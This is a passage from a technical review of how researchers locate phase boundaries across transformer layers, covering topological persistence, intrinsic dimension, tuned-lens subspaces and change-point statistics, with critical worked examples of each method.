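- From the middle to the late layers, fewer short-lived holes form. Persistence at α = −1 levels off at a high value, while persistence at α = 2 falls. The researchers read this as a period of small adjustments.
- In the last two or three layers, births rise steeply and persistence drops, as the model rearranges the texts to produce its output.

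Only the last boundary comes with even an approximate layer number, and the second and third phases shade into each other.

### A peak that the averaging can produce

The peak in persistence at α = 2 is weaker evidence for a middle phase than it appears, because the formula can give middle layers higher values even when all layers behave alike. Suppose every layer of a 32-layer model has the same number of holes, and 90% of them survive into the next layer. The formula then gives 0.11 at the first and last layers and 0.30 in the middle. The average for an end layer includes layers up to 31 steps away, where hardly any of its holes survive, while no layer is more than 16 steps from the middle. The formula for births also divides by a sum of distances, so its curve for long-lived holes can peak near the middle for the same reason.

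Other results are harder to explain this way. With α = −1, the same imaginary model gives a low symmetrical hump, from 0.57 at the ends to 0.66 in the middle. The measured curve for Llama 3 instead climbs into the second half of the model, stays level and drops suddenly in the last few layers. Unaveraged counts of holes by birth layer and lifetime also show that holes born after the halfway point tend to last longer than earlier ones. Together these results support rapid early turnover, greater stability in the second half and a late disruption, but they are weaker evidence that the second and third phases are distinct.

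Differences between models at the same layer are also informative, because all four have the same number of layers and therefore the same distortion. Pythia had the highest peak at α = 2 and Mistral the lowest.

### Shuffled text and other checks

Gardinazzi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each SST sentence and repeated the analysis on Llama 3. Births of short-lived holes barely changed, so the rapid early turnover doesn't depend on grammar. Persistence fell in the second half of the model, which suggests that stability there depends on coherent text. Births of long-lived holes in the middle layers peaked higher for shuffled text, which the researchers don't explain. Final punctuation may have contributed to these differences, because the SST texts are whole sentences.

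The curves had similar shapes in Llama 2 13B, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, and results for different subset sizes agreed to within a standard deviation. The four datasets also gave broadly similar curves, except that short-range persistence dipped in the middle layers for most of the five programming and markup languages tested, most visibly Java and C. The researchers tested only trained models, so part of the pattern could come from the architecture rather than from training.

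Another check addressed a known weakness of nearest-neighbour graphs, which use the order of distances but not their size. At each layer, the researchers removed edges shorter than a threshold distance, chosen so that the graph broke into about 500 pieces. Persistence kept much the same shape for loops, and the separate pieces showed that shape too, so the shortest edges are unlikely to produce the result. However, the remaining edges all come from the nearest-neighbour graph, so the check doesn't show what a complex built purely by distance would give.

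### Removing layers to test the phases

To test their interpretation, Gardinazzi and colleagues removed five consecutive layers at a time, moving the block two layers deeper for each new test. On WinoGrande, the pronoun benchmark, removing early layers brought accuracy close to chance. Accuracy rose as the block moved deeper, levelled off after the middle layers and dropped again near the end. MMLU and HellaSwag gave qualitatively similar results.

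This pattern is similar to that of single-layer deletions, except that the tolerant layers are in the second half. The rise is too gradual to show a clear boundary between the first two phases. In Llama 3 and Mistral, accuracy already dropped when the block covered the end of the third phase, which fits the proposed phases poorly because the holes should still be stable there. Tests with smaller blocks on MMLU traced this drop to the last two or three layers of that phase.

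The researchers then used the third phase to decide which layers to prune. They computed persistence at each layer on the Pile and removed every layer whose persistence was within 10% of the maximum. They compared this zigzag rule with two rules based on the similarity of hidden states. Those two rules always selected the same layers when removing the same number. The last three columns give accuracy in per cent for the intact model, the zigzag rule and the similarity rules.

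| Model | Removed by zigzag | Removed by similarity | MMLU | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 20–27 | 21–28 | 45.7 / 37.4 / 44.0 | 58.5 / 44.7 / 42.8 | 74.4 / 68.7 / 67.7 |
| Llama 3 | 20–28 | 20–28 | 65.1 / 53.4 / 53.4 | 61.4 / 41.6 / 41.6 | 77.1 / 70.0 / 70.0 |
| Mistral | 20–29 | 19–28 | 62.4 / 53.2 / 38.2 | 62.8 / 36.7 / 34.5 | 77.4 / 66.5 / 63.8 |
| Pythia | 19–29 | 18–28 | not tested | 49.7 / 31.4 / 35.0 | 63.3 / 55.7 / 58.1 |

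The zigzag rule won five of these eleven comparisons, tied three and lost three. On three further benchmarks, it won three comparisons, tied three and lost four. Its largest win and largest loss each came from swapping a single layer. In Mistral, removing layer 29 instead of layer 19 raised the MMLU score by 15 points. In Llama 2, removing layer 20 instead of layer 28 lowered it by 6.6 points. The two approaches remove nearly all the same layers, so these results are weak evidence on whether topology is a better guide than similarity. The intact models did far better on HellaSwag than either pruned version, so even the stable layers contribute a good deal to the output.

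### Why other studies find few loops

Some studies of transformers have found hardly any loops, or loops that change little with depth. Most of these studies used a different point cloud, a different complex or both.

Kapil and Upla (2026), in *TGO-IV*, followed the tokens of a single image through a 12-layer vision transformer. At each layer they built a distance-based complex from 197 points in 384 dimensions. They found few loops, all short-lived, and similar curves at every depth. This is weak evidence against phases in language models, because it comes from one image and one small image model. Kapil and Upla also warn that 197 points sample the space too sparsely to recover its shape. They did find some variation across layers, with the lists of holes changing more around layers 3, 10 and 12 than elsewhere.

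Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025), in *What are you sinking?*, looked for loops in attention graphs rather than hidden states, treating two tokens as close when one attends strongly to the other. They found few loops in decoder-only models such as Llama 3.1 and Mistral, because the attention sink at the first token gives the graph the shape of a star, which contains no loops. The encoder models BERT and XLM-RoBERTa had many loops in their early layers. These results don't conflict with Gardinazzi and colleagues' results, because hidden states can form loops whatever the attention graph looks like. *HalluZig* (2026) also analyses attention graphs, but links them across layers with zigzag persistence to detect false statements in a model's output.

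Two studies of language models are closer comparisons. Fitz and colleagues built distance-based complexes from the tokens of single sentences and found less topological complexity in GPT-type models than in LSTMs, an older recurrent design. *TIPS* (2026) builds such complexes from the tokens of single questions and notes that some questions have no loops at some layers. A short sentence provides only a dozen or so points, which limits the number of possible loops.

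The choice of complex strongly affects how many loops appear and how clearly they stand out. Suppose four texts form a square-like ring whose sides have length 10 and whose diagonals both have length 10.5, which is possible in a high-dimensional space. In a distance-based complex, the loop appears at ε = 10 and fills at 10.5, so it looks like noise. In a nearest-neighbour graph with k = 2, each text is linked only to its two neighbours along the sides, so the loop is present just as it would be if the diagonals had length 14. This case is common because distances in high-dimensional clouds are often nearly equal.

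Nearest-neighbour graphs also produce many loops. With 500 texts and k = 4, the graph has up to 2,000 edges. Connecting all 500 points takes only 499 edges, and each additional edge closes a loop, though some of these loops are triangles, which are filled in immediately. Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN*, put the maximum at roughly (k − 1)N loops for N points, or 1,500 here. They applied the same zigzag method, also with k = 4, to a transformer that makes predictions from tables. One of their test datasets lay on a rolled-up sheet, which has no true loops, but loops formed inside the model and became more common as they added noise. A large number of loops in a language model is therefore not evidence that its texts lie on a ring-shaped surface.

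Distance-based complexes can also produce many spurious loops. Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, applied one to last-token states from many prompts. As a control, they generated normally distributed random points, matching the number of points and dimensions in the real data. The random cloud had about 238 loops, so a loop count needs a random baseline under either rule.

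The type of cloud seems to matter less for whether phases appear. In *Topology-Aware Layer Pruning for Large Vision-Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied nearest-neighbour graphs and zigzag persistence to the tokens of one input, using two models that process images or video along with text. They still found clear differences with depth. Many holes formed in the shallow layers, while the middle and deep layers were more consistent. Their models and inputs differ too much from Gardinazzi and colleagues' for a direct comparison, but the result shows that the pattern of holes can change with depth even when the cloud isn't built from many texts.

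Counting holes and tracking them can also give different results. A model could have 1,000 loops at every layer, with none of those in the first ten layers lasting beyond one layer and all of those in the next ten lasting throughout. Ordinary persistent homology would find the same number of loops at every layer, while zigzag persistence would show a sharp change in how long they last. A study that finds no change in the number of loops therefore need not contradict one that finds phases in their lifetimes.

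Differences in the type of complex, the number of points and the tracking method could together explain most of the disagreement, but no study has varied them separately in one language model. Doing so would require making two kinds of point cloud from the same texts, one of last tokens and one of tokens within a text, with equal numbers of points. It would also require building both types of complex on each cloud and applying zigzag tracking to each complex.

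### What a hole among texts means

The model processes each text separately, so a ring of four texts exists only in the researcher's sample, and no attention head or MLP has access to it. Adding 500 more texts could place new ones between A and B, break the ring and create others. Individual holes are therefore of little interest, but their distribution over birth layers and lifetimes can be stable from sample to sample. This distribution describes how the layers rearrange texts relative to one another.

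Holes can have long lifetimes even when the layers make important changes. For example, a layer that added the same large vector to every last-token state would leave every hole intact, even if the model could not work without that layer. A hole can also die because of a trivial change, such as a text's fourth- and fifth-nearest neighbours swapping places.

The paper's clearest example of a meaningful loop uses prompts about the months, which have a known circular order. Gardinazzi and colleagues gave Mistral twelve prompts asking which month comes four months after a given one, and built graphs with k = 2. At the position of the month's name, a long-lived loop lasted from layer 5 to layer 14. At the final word "is", where the model must produce the answer, one lasted from layer 21 to layer 32. The loops appeared at very different depths in the same prompts, so a phase found at the last token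 may not apply elsewhere in the text.

Even this example doesn't establish that the model uses the loop to calculate the answer. With only twelve points and two links from each, some loops could arise by chance. Repeating the analysis with twelve prompts about unrelated things would show how often that happens. To test whether the model uses the loop, researchers could move a hidden state part of the way around it, for instance from March to June, and check whether the model's answer also moves by three months.

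## Placing the boundaries

Most of the measures in the preceding sections give one number per layer. To divide the resulting curve into phases, researchers need a rule for choosing the layers where one phase ends and the next begins. The common rules use different criteria, but most return boundaries for almost any curve, including one that never changes abruptly.

### By eye, by threshold and by inflection point

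Many researchers choose boundaries by looking at a plot. Gardinazzi and colleagues, for example, inferred their four phases from the shapes of two curves. Someone looking at the whole curve can notice features that a fixed rule would miss, such as a second peak. But two readers may place the same boundary at different layers, and nobody can judge a thousand random curves the same way to learn how often they would see phases in noise.

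A numerical threshold is repeatable but can be just as arbitrary. *When Shallow Wins* (2026) averages the length of the hidden states at each layer, computes the change from one layer to the next, and marks a transition wherever the change is at or above the 75th percentile, so about a quarter of the layers always qualify. If the average length grew by exactly 5% at every layer of a 32-layer model, the rule would mark the last eight layers, because 5% of a larger length is a larger change. Gardinazzi and colleagues' pruning rule selects every layer within 10% of the maximum persistence, so it also returns a result for any curve.

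Cheng and colleagues used an inflection point to mark the edges of their peak in intrinsic dimension. On the far side of a peak, the inflection point is where the fall is steepest. They end the peak at the nearest inflection point after the maximum. The peak begins at about the same height on the rising side: walking back from the maximum, it is the last layer whose dimension is at least as high as at the end. (Their wording could also mean the layer just before the maximum, but the peaks they report are much wider than that.)

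Suppose the dimension at layers 5 to 13 is 10, 13, 17, 20, 21, 20, 17, 13 and 10. The steepest fall is between layers 11 and 12. If the peak ends at layer 12, where the dimension is 13, it starts at layer 6, where the dimension is the same, and is seven layers wide. If it ends at layer 11, it starts at layer 7 and is only five layers wide.

The start of the peak also depends on how the curve falls after its maximum. If the values after the maximum were 20, 18, 16.5 and 16 instead, the peak would start at layer 8, even though the rise is the same. Cheng and colleagues found that models with an earlier peak predict text better, and this rule may affect which models count as having an earlier peak. Inflection points are also sensitive to noise. Finding one means comparing successive differences, and if each layer's value has an independent error, the error in that comparison is about 2.4 times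 as large as the error in a single value.

A smooth bell curve also has inflection points, so the rule would assign it boundaries. Cheng and colleagues call their rule a convention. They use it to mark the edges of a peak, and rely on other evidence, such as the peak's reduction on shuffled text, to show that the peak exists.

### The point farthest from a chord

Lombardo and colleagues adapt Kneedle, a method for finding the bend in a curve. They draw a straight line between the two ends of the curve and choose the point on the curve farthest from that line. To get two boundaries, they split the curve at the middle layer and apply the method to each half.

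The table gives an example curve over 12 layers, with one chord from layer 1 to layer 6 and another from layer 6 to layer 12. It lists vertical gaps, which are proportional to perpendicular distances along a given chord, so either measure leads to the same choice.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
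| Chord | 0.40 | 0.482 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.728 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Gap | 0 | 0.068 | 0.116 | 0.134 | 0.072 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0 |

The largest gaps are at layers 4 and 9, which divide the curve into a rise, a plateau and a fall. Most people would probably choose similar layers by eye.

Now consider a curve with no corners, the parabola f(x) = 4x(1 − x), where x is relative depth. The chord across the first half is 2x, so the gap is

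4x(1 − x) − 2x = 2x(1 − 2x)

This is largest at x = 0.25, and by symmetry the other boundary is at 0.75. Any other parabola, however shallow, gives the same two locations. The method can therefore locate boundaries if they exist, but it cannot show that they do.

Raising Kneedle's sensitivity setting, S, makes it less likely to declare a bend. *Parameter Examples*, in the documentation for the Python version, kneed, describes S as roughly the number of flat points to expect before declaring a bend. Lombardo and colleagues' formula has no such threshold and always picks the farthest point.

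### Three phases in Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2

Lombardo and colleagues trained a tuned lens for each layer of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models, which had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They trained the lenses on a 226-million-token subset of SlimPajama, a mixture of web pages, code, scientific papers and encyclopedia articles.

They write each lens matrix as I + A_l, so that A_l contains only the correction at layer l. A singular value decomposition of A_l finds the directions in the hidden state to which the correction responds most strongly. The top k of these directions span what they call the predictive readout subspace. To compare neighbouring layers, they compute the readout subspace similarity:

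RSS_l = (1/k) Σ cos θ_r

The θ_r are the k principal angles between the subspaces of layers l and l+1. Two planes in ordinary space that meet at 60 degrees share a line, so their principal angles are 0 and 60 degrees, and their similarity is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. Identical subspaces score 1 and perpendicular ones score 0. But unrelated subspaces usually score above zero. Two random subspaces of a high-dimensional space would score about 0.33 when k is 15% of the dimensions and 0.64 when k is 50%.

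The similarity rose in the early layers, stayed roughly level and then fell. Lombardo and colleagues smoothed each curve with a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of two layers, then found the two breakpoints once each with k set to 5%, 10% and 15% of the dimensions. For each boundary, they took the most common of the three estimates, or the median if all three differed.

On average, the first phase covered 19.8% of the depth (± 6.9), the second 59.0% (± 12.4) and the third 21.2% (± 8.6). These averages depend on which models are in the sample, because the first and third phases are hardly longer in deeper models. Each extra layer of depth added 0.89 layers to the middle phase in Qwen and 0.62 in OLMo, so a deeper set of models would have a larger average share for the middle phase.

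These averages put the boundaries at 19.8% and 78.8% of depth, not far from the 25% and 75% that the method returns for a parabola. The growth with depth fits a parabola less well, because each extra layer would then add a quarter of a layer to each outer phase. OLMo's first phase grew by almost exactly that much, 0.26 layers per extra layer, but Qwen's grew by only 0.11, and the last phases grew by 0.11 or less. This is decent evidence that the rise and the fall take up a nearly fixed number of layers, at least in Qwen. A smooth curve with a widening flat top would also produce this pattern.

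#### What the phases are said to do

In the first phase, which the researchers call Seeding Multiplexing, they think the layers add many candidate tokens to the residual stream in overlapping directions. Effective rank rises during this phase, and the share of positions where the lens's top-ranked token matches the model's eventual output rises from 20% to 35%. In Qwen, the MLP's updates are 2.4 to 3.2 times as long as attention's, while in OLMo the two are closer in length.

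In the second phase, Hoisting Overriding, one candidate is supposed to pull ahead of the others. The lens's share rises to about 56% while effective rank stays stable, but the uncorrected logit lens still ranks the output first at only 3–10% of positions.

The last phase, Focal Convergence, is thought to write the winning token in the form the final readout uses. The updates become up to ten times as long and concentrate on fewer directions, and the logit lens's share rises to 30–50%. The MLP's updates are larger than attention's in both families.

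Much of this evidence would look similar if there were no boundaries between the phases. The lens's accuracy changes smoothly across all three phases in all eight models, and the updates lengthen throughout. Any quantity that grows with depth has a higher average in the last fifth of the layers than in the earlier ones, wherever the phase begins. The peak in effective rank near the first boundary is better evidence for that boundary, because it is computed from the hidden states without the lens.

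The fall in similarity near the output may also come partly from the lens. The model's own readout needs less correction toward the final layer, where it needs none. The leading directions of a smaller correction may be harder to estimate, and RSS weights small and large corrections equally. Training two lenses for the same layer on different texts would show how similar their subspaces are when the model has not changed.

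Lombardo and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two families of decoder-only models with standard residual connections, and only one corpus. They also say that their evidence for what the phases do is correlational, since they didn't intervene on the models.

### What the curve fits support

To justify looking for exactly two breakpoints, Lombardo and colleagues fitted four types of curve to the similarity profiles. Two of these, the generalised normal and an asymmetric version of it, always have a single peak. The other two, the Beta and Kumaraswamy curves, can take more shapes but did not consistently fit better. They conclude that the profiles have a single peak and so divide naturally into a rise, a plateau and a fall.

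A high R² for a smooth hump can't show that the bends are abrupt. If anything, it supports the rival explanation, since none of the four curve types contains a breakpoint. The researchers did not fit a curve with two abrupt changes for comparison. The generalised normal could have helped, because one of its parameters controls its shape, from an ordinary bell to a flat top with nearly vertical sides. The fitted value of that parameter would be better evidence about abruptness than R² is.

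The comparison with more flexible curves is also limited, because Beta and Kumaraswamy curves can be U-shaped or slope in one direction but can't have two separate humps. Their failure to fit better therefore doesn't rule out a second hump. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) tracked individual concepts across the layers of 35 models and frequently found several peaks for a single concept. In one model, the curve for temporal order peaked at 17% and 50% of depth, and a rule designed to find one region would have found only the deeper peak.

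That paper's alternative is to put a boundary at the lowest point between each pair of neighbouring peaks. The number of regions can then vary, but every layer is assigned to one, and the first and last boundaries are the ends of the model.

Lombardo and colleagues also found that their boundaries varied little for values of k from 1% to 50% of the dimensions, with a standard deviation of at most 3.9% of depth. They take this as evidence that the phases don't come from the detection method. But a parabola, which has no abrupt changes, would also give the same two boundaries at every k, so the stability isn't evidence that the change is abrupt. The smoothing also makes it harder to tell whether the change is abrupt, because it turns a jump between two neighbouring layers into a slope about five layers wide.

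Agreement across models on the number of phases has a similar weakness, because it is informative only if the rule could have returned a different number. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026), for example, reports three phase transitions in each of GPT-2, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5, though it also describes a three-phase structure, which would have only two internal boundaries.

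### Penalised change-point search

Statisticians have methods that choose the number of boundaries as well as their locations. Truong, Oudre and Vayatis (2018), in *Selective review of offline change point detection methods*, describe them as a combination of a cost function, a search method and a constraint on the number of changes. The search minimises

Σ cost(segment) + β × number of boundaries

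The cost function is low when the values within a segment are alike, and the penalty β is added for each boundary. The search finds boundaries in noise if β is too small and misses real changes if β is too large.

A simple way to score a segment is to sum the squared deviations from its average. For the 12-layer curve in the table, the lowest possible total is 0.243 with no boundaries, 0.143 with one, 0.038 with two and 0.026 with three. At β = 0.05, two boundaries are best, and they fall after layers 2 and 10, whereas the chord method gave layers 4 and 9. At β = 0.2, no boundaries are best, and at β = 0.005, six are best.

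Standard formulas for β don't solve this problem. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) sets β to σ² log n in this setting, where σ² is the noise variance and n the number of layers. If averaging over many texts has reduced the noise at each layer to a standard deviation of 0.01, β is about 0.00025, and the search places seven boundaries in a 12-layer model. The cost assumes that each phase is level, so the search approximates every slope by a series of level steps. Fitting a straight line to each segment suits sloping curves better, although with a small enough penalty the search would still divide a parabola into several pieces.

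The search method matters less for layers than for longer signals. Binary segmentation finds the best single boundary, then splits each resulting piece in the same way. It is fast, but it chooses the first boundary while the signal still contains other changes, and it is imprecise when changes are close together.

PELT, which Killick and colleagues introduced in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (2011), finds the exact minimum when the penalty is proportional to the number of boundaries. It processes the values in order and records the best division of those processed so far. It saves time by discarding positions that can no longer be the best place for the most recent boundary, as *Efficient penalty search for multiple changepoint problems* (2014) explains. But a 32-layer model has only 465 possible placements of two boundaries, so a researcher can try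 them all.

Trying every division also shows how close the alternatives are to the best one. In the 12-layer example, boundaries after layers 2 and 9 score 0.055 and those after layers 3 and 10 score 0.057, compared with 0.038 for the best pair. Truong and colleagues describe a method that lists the best few divisions and gives more weight to boundaries that appear in many of them.

The mathematical guarantees for these methods are of little help with layers. They mostly apply as the signal becomes infinitely long, and even then concern a boundary's relative position, not its exact index. Many of the underlying models also assume independent values, but neighbouring layers share most of the same residual stream.

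Established methods can also disagree widely. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, looked for the training step at which a model began to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They compared a method based on differences in averages with a search using the software package that accompanies Truong and colleagues' review. For one group of nine sentence types, the average change point over 30,800 training steps was step 20,367 with the first method and step 6,994 with the second. The first method may be biased towards the start and end of training because it doesn't account for the noise in averages of short segments. The same problem can arise when looking for change points across layers instead of training steps.

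### Checking a boundary

The most important check is to compare the measurements with simulated curves that have no boundaries. One can make several hundred of these by fitting a smooth curve to the measurements and adding random noise as large as the variation between text samples, then run the whole boundary search, including any smoothing, on each. The evidence for a boundary is stronger if adding boundaries improves the fit to the real curve more than it does for nearly all the simulated ones.

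The chord method can use the size of the gap in the same way. For the symmetric parabola, the largest gap in each half is 25% of the rise or fall in that half. In the 12-layer example, the gaps are 33% and 44%, so the curve has more of a corner than a parabola. A smooth curve with a flatter top might still match it, so the test needs a smooth alternative that fits the data well.

Recomputing the boundary on many samples of the texts shows how precisely the data determine its position. Many resampling schemes draw texts with replacement, which produces duplicates. These are at distance zero from each other, so they distort any measure based on nearest neighbours. Smaller samples drawn without replacement are safer for those measures.

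Lombardo and colleagues varied k but not the texts used to train the lenses. Their similarity curve comes from the lens weights, so resampling the texts would require training new lenses. Training took from a few hours for the smallest models to about four days for the largest, so they could have repeated the training for at least the small models.

Researchers can test the boundaries on texts they didn't use to choose them. They can fit a smooth curve and a curve with boundaries to measurements from half the texts, then compare how well each predicts the measurements from the other half. Cheng and colleagues already had five separate sets of sequences from each corpus, which would be enough for this test.

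### Testing phases on the data that defined them

Researchers sometimes place a boundary where a curve changes most, then test on the same texts whether the layers on either side differ. The test will nearly always find a difference, because they have already picked the most favourable of the 31 possible cuts in a 32-layer model, and an ordinary p-value is valid only for a cut chosen in advance. Even a curve that rises steadily, with no distinct phases, has a lower average before any cut than after it.

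Testing a boundary on new texts guards only against choosing one that happens to suit the original texts. A measure that rises smoothly across the layers will do so in new texts too, and its averages before and after the boundary will still differ. The held-out test therefore has to check whether distinct phases fit the new data better than a smooth curve does.

In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) claim that a model's false answers arise in a phase transition between layers. They studied Gemma-2-9B, whose 42 layers they number from 0 to 41. At each layer they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes a hidden state by a small number of active features out of 131,072. They measured the squared distance from each text's features to the average for factual answers, and called this distance energy. They then subtracted the average energy of factual answers from that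 of false ones at each layer, and divided the resulting curve into phases.

Their transition zone starts at the first of three successive layers with positive growth and ends at the curve's highest point after that. This placed the zone at layers 23 to 35, with a stable phase before it and a plateau after. The rule would find a zone in most curves. A curve of positive values that moved up or down at random at each of its 41 steps would contain three successive rises about 96% of the time. Ending the zone at the maximum ensures that the curve is higher at the end of the zone than at the start.

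The energy gap grew 20.7-fold within the zone. Because energy is a squared distance, the gap could grow this much if all the feature vectors became about 4.5 times as long, even if their directions didn't change. Chen and colleagues don't report the result with the vectors rescaled to a fixed length.

They then tested whether the phases differ and found a difference of 1.64 standard deviations between the stable phase and the transition zone (p < 0.001), which they take as strong evidence of a qualitative shift. The test has 1,798 degrees of freedom, which matches their full set of 1,800 texts. In their resampling experiment, they also used all 1,800 to locate the zone. A passage on computing requirements suggests that they used only the training texts to locate it, but those make up at least 70% of the same set. Either way, they located the zone and tested the difference on most or all of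 the same texts, so the p-value is not evidence that the boundary is real.

At the other boundary, the transition zone and the plateau differed by 0.12 standard deviations (p = 0.342), and Chen and colleagues conclude that layer 35 marks the energy peak. But the rule had already put the end of the zone at the maximum, and failing to find a difference between two phases is hardly evidence for a boundary between them. The figures also seem inconsistent, because with 900 texts in each group, a difference of 0.12 standard deviations would give a p-value of about 0.01.

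Their resampling is more useful because it shows that the rule locates the start of the zone much more precisely than the end. Across 1,000 samples of the texts, the start stayed between layers 23 and 25, while the end ranged from layer 35 to layer 39 and fell after layer 35 in about a third of the samples.

Chen and colleagues also used 4,000 held-out questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge dataset, but only to test their detector of false answers. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random false answer as more suspicious than a random true one, was 0.80 with features from layers 23 to 35 and 0.79 with features from all layers. This suggests that the zone contains most of the features the detector needs. They did not locate the zone again on the TriviaQA texts, so they did not test whether its boundaries stay the same in new data.

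## Checking the boundaries across models, datasets and measures

A boundary found in one model on one set of texts may not exist in other models or texts. Repeating the measurement on them can test whether the curve has the same shape, such as a rise followed by a fall, and whether it bends at the same relative depth. A study can give good evidence about the shape but very little about the depth of the bend.

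The usual statistic is the correlation between two curves plotted over relative depth, but a high correlation doesn't show that the curves share boundaries. For example, the parabola 4x(1 − x) has no abrupt bends and therefore no boundaries. It still correlates at 0.97 with a curve that has boundaries at depths 0.25 and 0.75, rising linearly until the first, staying level until the second and then falling linearly. Correlation is better at detecting a shift. Moving the parabola's peak from 0.5 to 0.55 lowers its correlation with the original to 0.93, and moving the peak to 0.6 lowers the correlation to 0.79.

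### Twenty-eight models on multiple-choice questions

Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, estimated intrinsic dimension at every layer of 28 models, from families including GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Phi and Gemma. They used multiple-choice questions from ten datasets, and based each estimate on the hidden states of the last token of every prompt in one dataset. Their estimators were TwoNN, GRIDE and a maximum-likelihood estimator that takes more neighbours into account. Most estimates were between 5 and 37, while the models' hidden states have 768 to 4,096 coordinates.

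Joshi and colleagues measured the MLP's output and the residual stream after the layer added that output. The dimension of the MLP's output rose, peaked in the middle layers and fell. The dimension of the residual stream changed more smoothly and tended to either keep rising or keep falling. Cheng and colleagues also found a peak in the middle layers, but in the residual stream. The prompts may explain this difference. Joshi and colleagues used a template for each dataset, so the prompts in a dataset probably all end in the same token, while Cheng and colleagues cut their texts at arbitrary words.

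The peak also depended on the task. It appeared only where the model did clearly better than guessing, and it was sharper on COPA, a test of cause and effect, than on the science questions in MMLU. On MMLU, the accuracy of answers read out with the logit lens rose most steeply after the peak. On arithmetic problems, accuracy in the larger Pythia models began to rise just after the dimension of the residual stream reached a low point. A peak in dimension is therefore an unreliable marker of the layer where a model reaches its answer, and Joshi and colleagues describe the link as correlational.

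The profiles of different models correlated strongly over relative depth, but larger models tended to peak earlier. Both can be true because a small shift barely lowers a correlation. This suggests that the curve has a similar shape across models, while the position of its peak changes with model size.

### A similar peak height in six small models

In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) measured six GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The clouds contained every token of passages from WikiText, about 1,800 hidden states per layer. In all six models, the dimension rose to a peak in the middle layers and then fell. (Mabrok calls this an hourglass, although the curve is highest in the middle.)

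TwoNN estimates peaked at 19.2 to 22.1 in every model, even though the hidden states had 768 coordinates in the smallest models and 2,048 in two of the largest. Maximum-likelihood estimates peaked at 23.1 to 29.8 and fell to between 11.2 and 17.4 by the last layer.

The peak heights could be similar partly because of the sample size. Nearest-neighbour methods underestimate dimension when points are scarce, so with about 1,800 points per layer in each model, true dimensions of 40 and 60 might both produce estimates in the twenties. Repeating the measurement with several sample sizes would show how much of the similarity remains. In any case, two models can have equally high peaks at quite different depths, so similar peak heights are weak evidence about boundaries.

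### Matching layers between models

Researchers can compare the layers of one model directly with those of another, instead of comparing two curves. Wolfram and Schein (2025) did this for a wide range of models in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*. Layers at corresponding depths in different models tended to arrange the texts similarly, even though the arrangement changed with depth within each model. This was equally true of early, middle and late layers.

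Such matches form a bright diagonal in a grid with one model's layers along each side, and Wolfram and Schein developed a statistical test for this pattern. The diagonal supports using relative depth as a common axis, but two models that changed at a steady rate, with no phases, would also produce one. Shared phases should appear as a chain of bright squares along the diagonal.

The exact path of the bright line also matters. If an opening phase has the same number of layers in a shallow model and a deep one, the best matches near the start would lie off the diagonal. A test for an overall diagonal could easily miss this. Cheng and colleagues' results show a larger departure from the diagonal, with OPT's peak layers matching those of other models despite coming about ten layers later.

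### Mixture-of-experts and state-space models

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several MLPs, called experts, and a learned router sends each token to only a few of them. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) computed TwoNN profiles for such models at two scales, and the profiles aligned closely over relative depth. In a separate series of checkpoints from an 8-billion-parameter model, the profile was visible early in training and persisted. This is good evidence that experts don't prevent a stable profile, at least in models from one research project. The paper separates shallow layers from deeper ones by a threshold on the dimension, so the boundary depends on the threshold chosen.

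State-space models such as Mamba replace attention with a memory that the model updates at each token. They still have a residual stream, so most geometric measures apply to them unchanged. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) measured the rank of the hidden states on two collections of long documents. In Mamba-1.4B, the rank at the final layer was 36% of its peak on one collection and 39% on the other, and in Mamba-2.8B it was 29% and 32%. Randomly reinitialising the weights raised the final rank from about 0.2 to between 0.56 and 0.75, so the low value comes from training. Two newer Mamba-3 models kept 47–66% of their peak rank. Rank can therefore fall in late layers without attention, though the size of the fall varies considerably among Mamba models.

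Mamba differs more clearly from the transformers at the last layer. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) measured how often nearest neighbours matched between two models. At 75% of depth, pairs that included Mamba agreed almost as often as pairs of transformers, with gaps of 0.014 and 0.004 on two test sets. The gaps were 0.16 and 0.17 at the last layer, because nearest neighbours changed sharply on entering that layer in Pythia, SmolLM2 and OLMo but only mildly in Mamba.

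But Qwen, also a transformer, changed even less than Mamba. An abrupt change at the last layer is therefore common in transformers but not universal, and the paper does not explain the difference. Final normalisation could contribute to the abrupt change, but Qwen and Mamba also use it.

In hybrid models, the architecture alone can create boundaries. Jamba2 alternates attention with runs of Mamba layers. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) measured about 500,000 hidden states from Jamba2 and found that the share of variance along the first principal component rose at each attention layer, then declined over the following Mamba layers. A boundary detector applied to this zigzag curve would find several boundaries, all predictable from the list of layer types.

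### When a model runs the same layers again

A looped model runs one block of layers several times in a single pass. If a block of eight layers runs four times, its last layer runs at relative depths of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Researchers can therefore test whether a phase depends on how much computation has already happened or on a layer's position within the block.

Blayney and colleagues studied four looped models, mainly on 256 school mathematics problems. They measured how widely each layer spreads its attention with a mixing score:

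mixing score = average over positions i ≥ 2 of H(A_i) / log i

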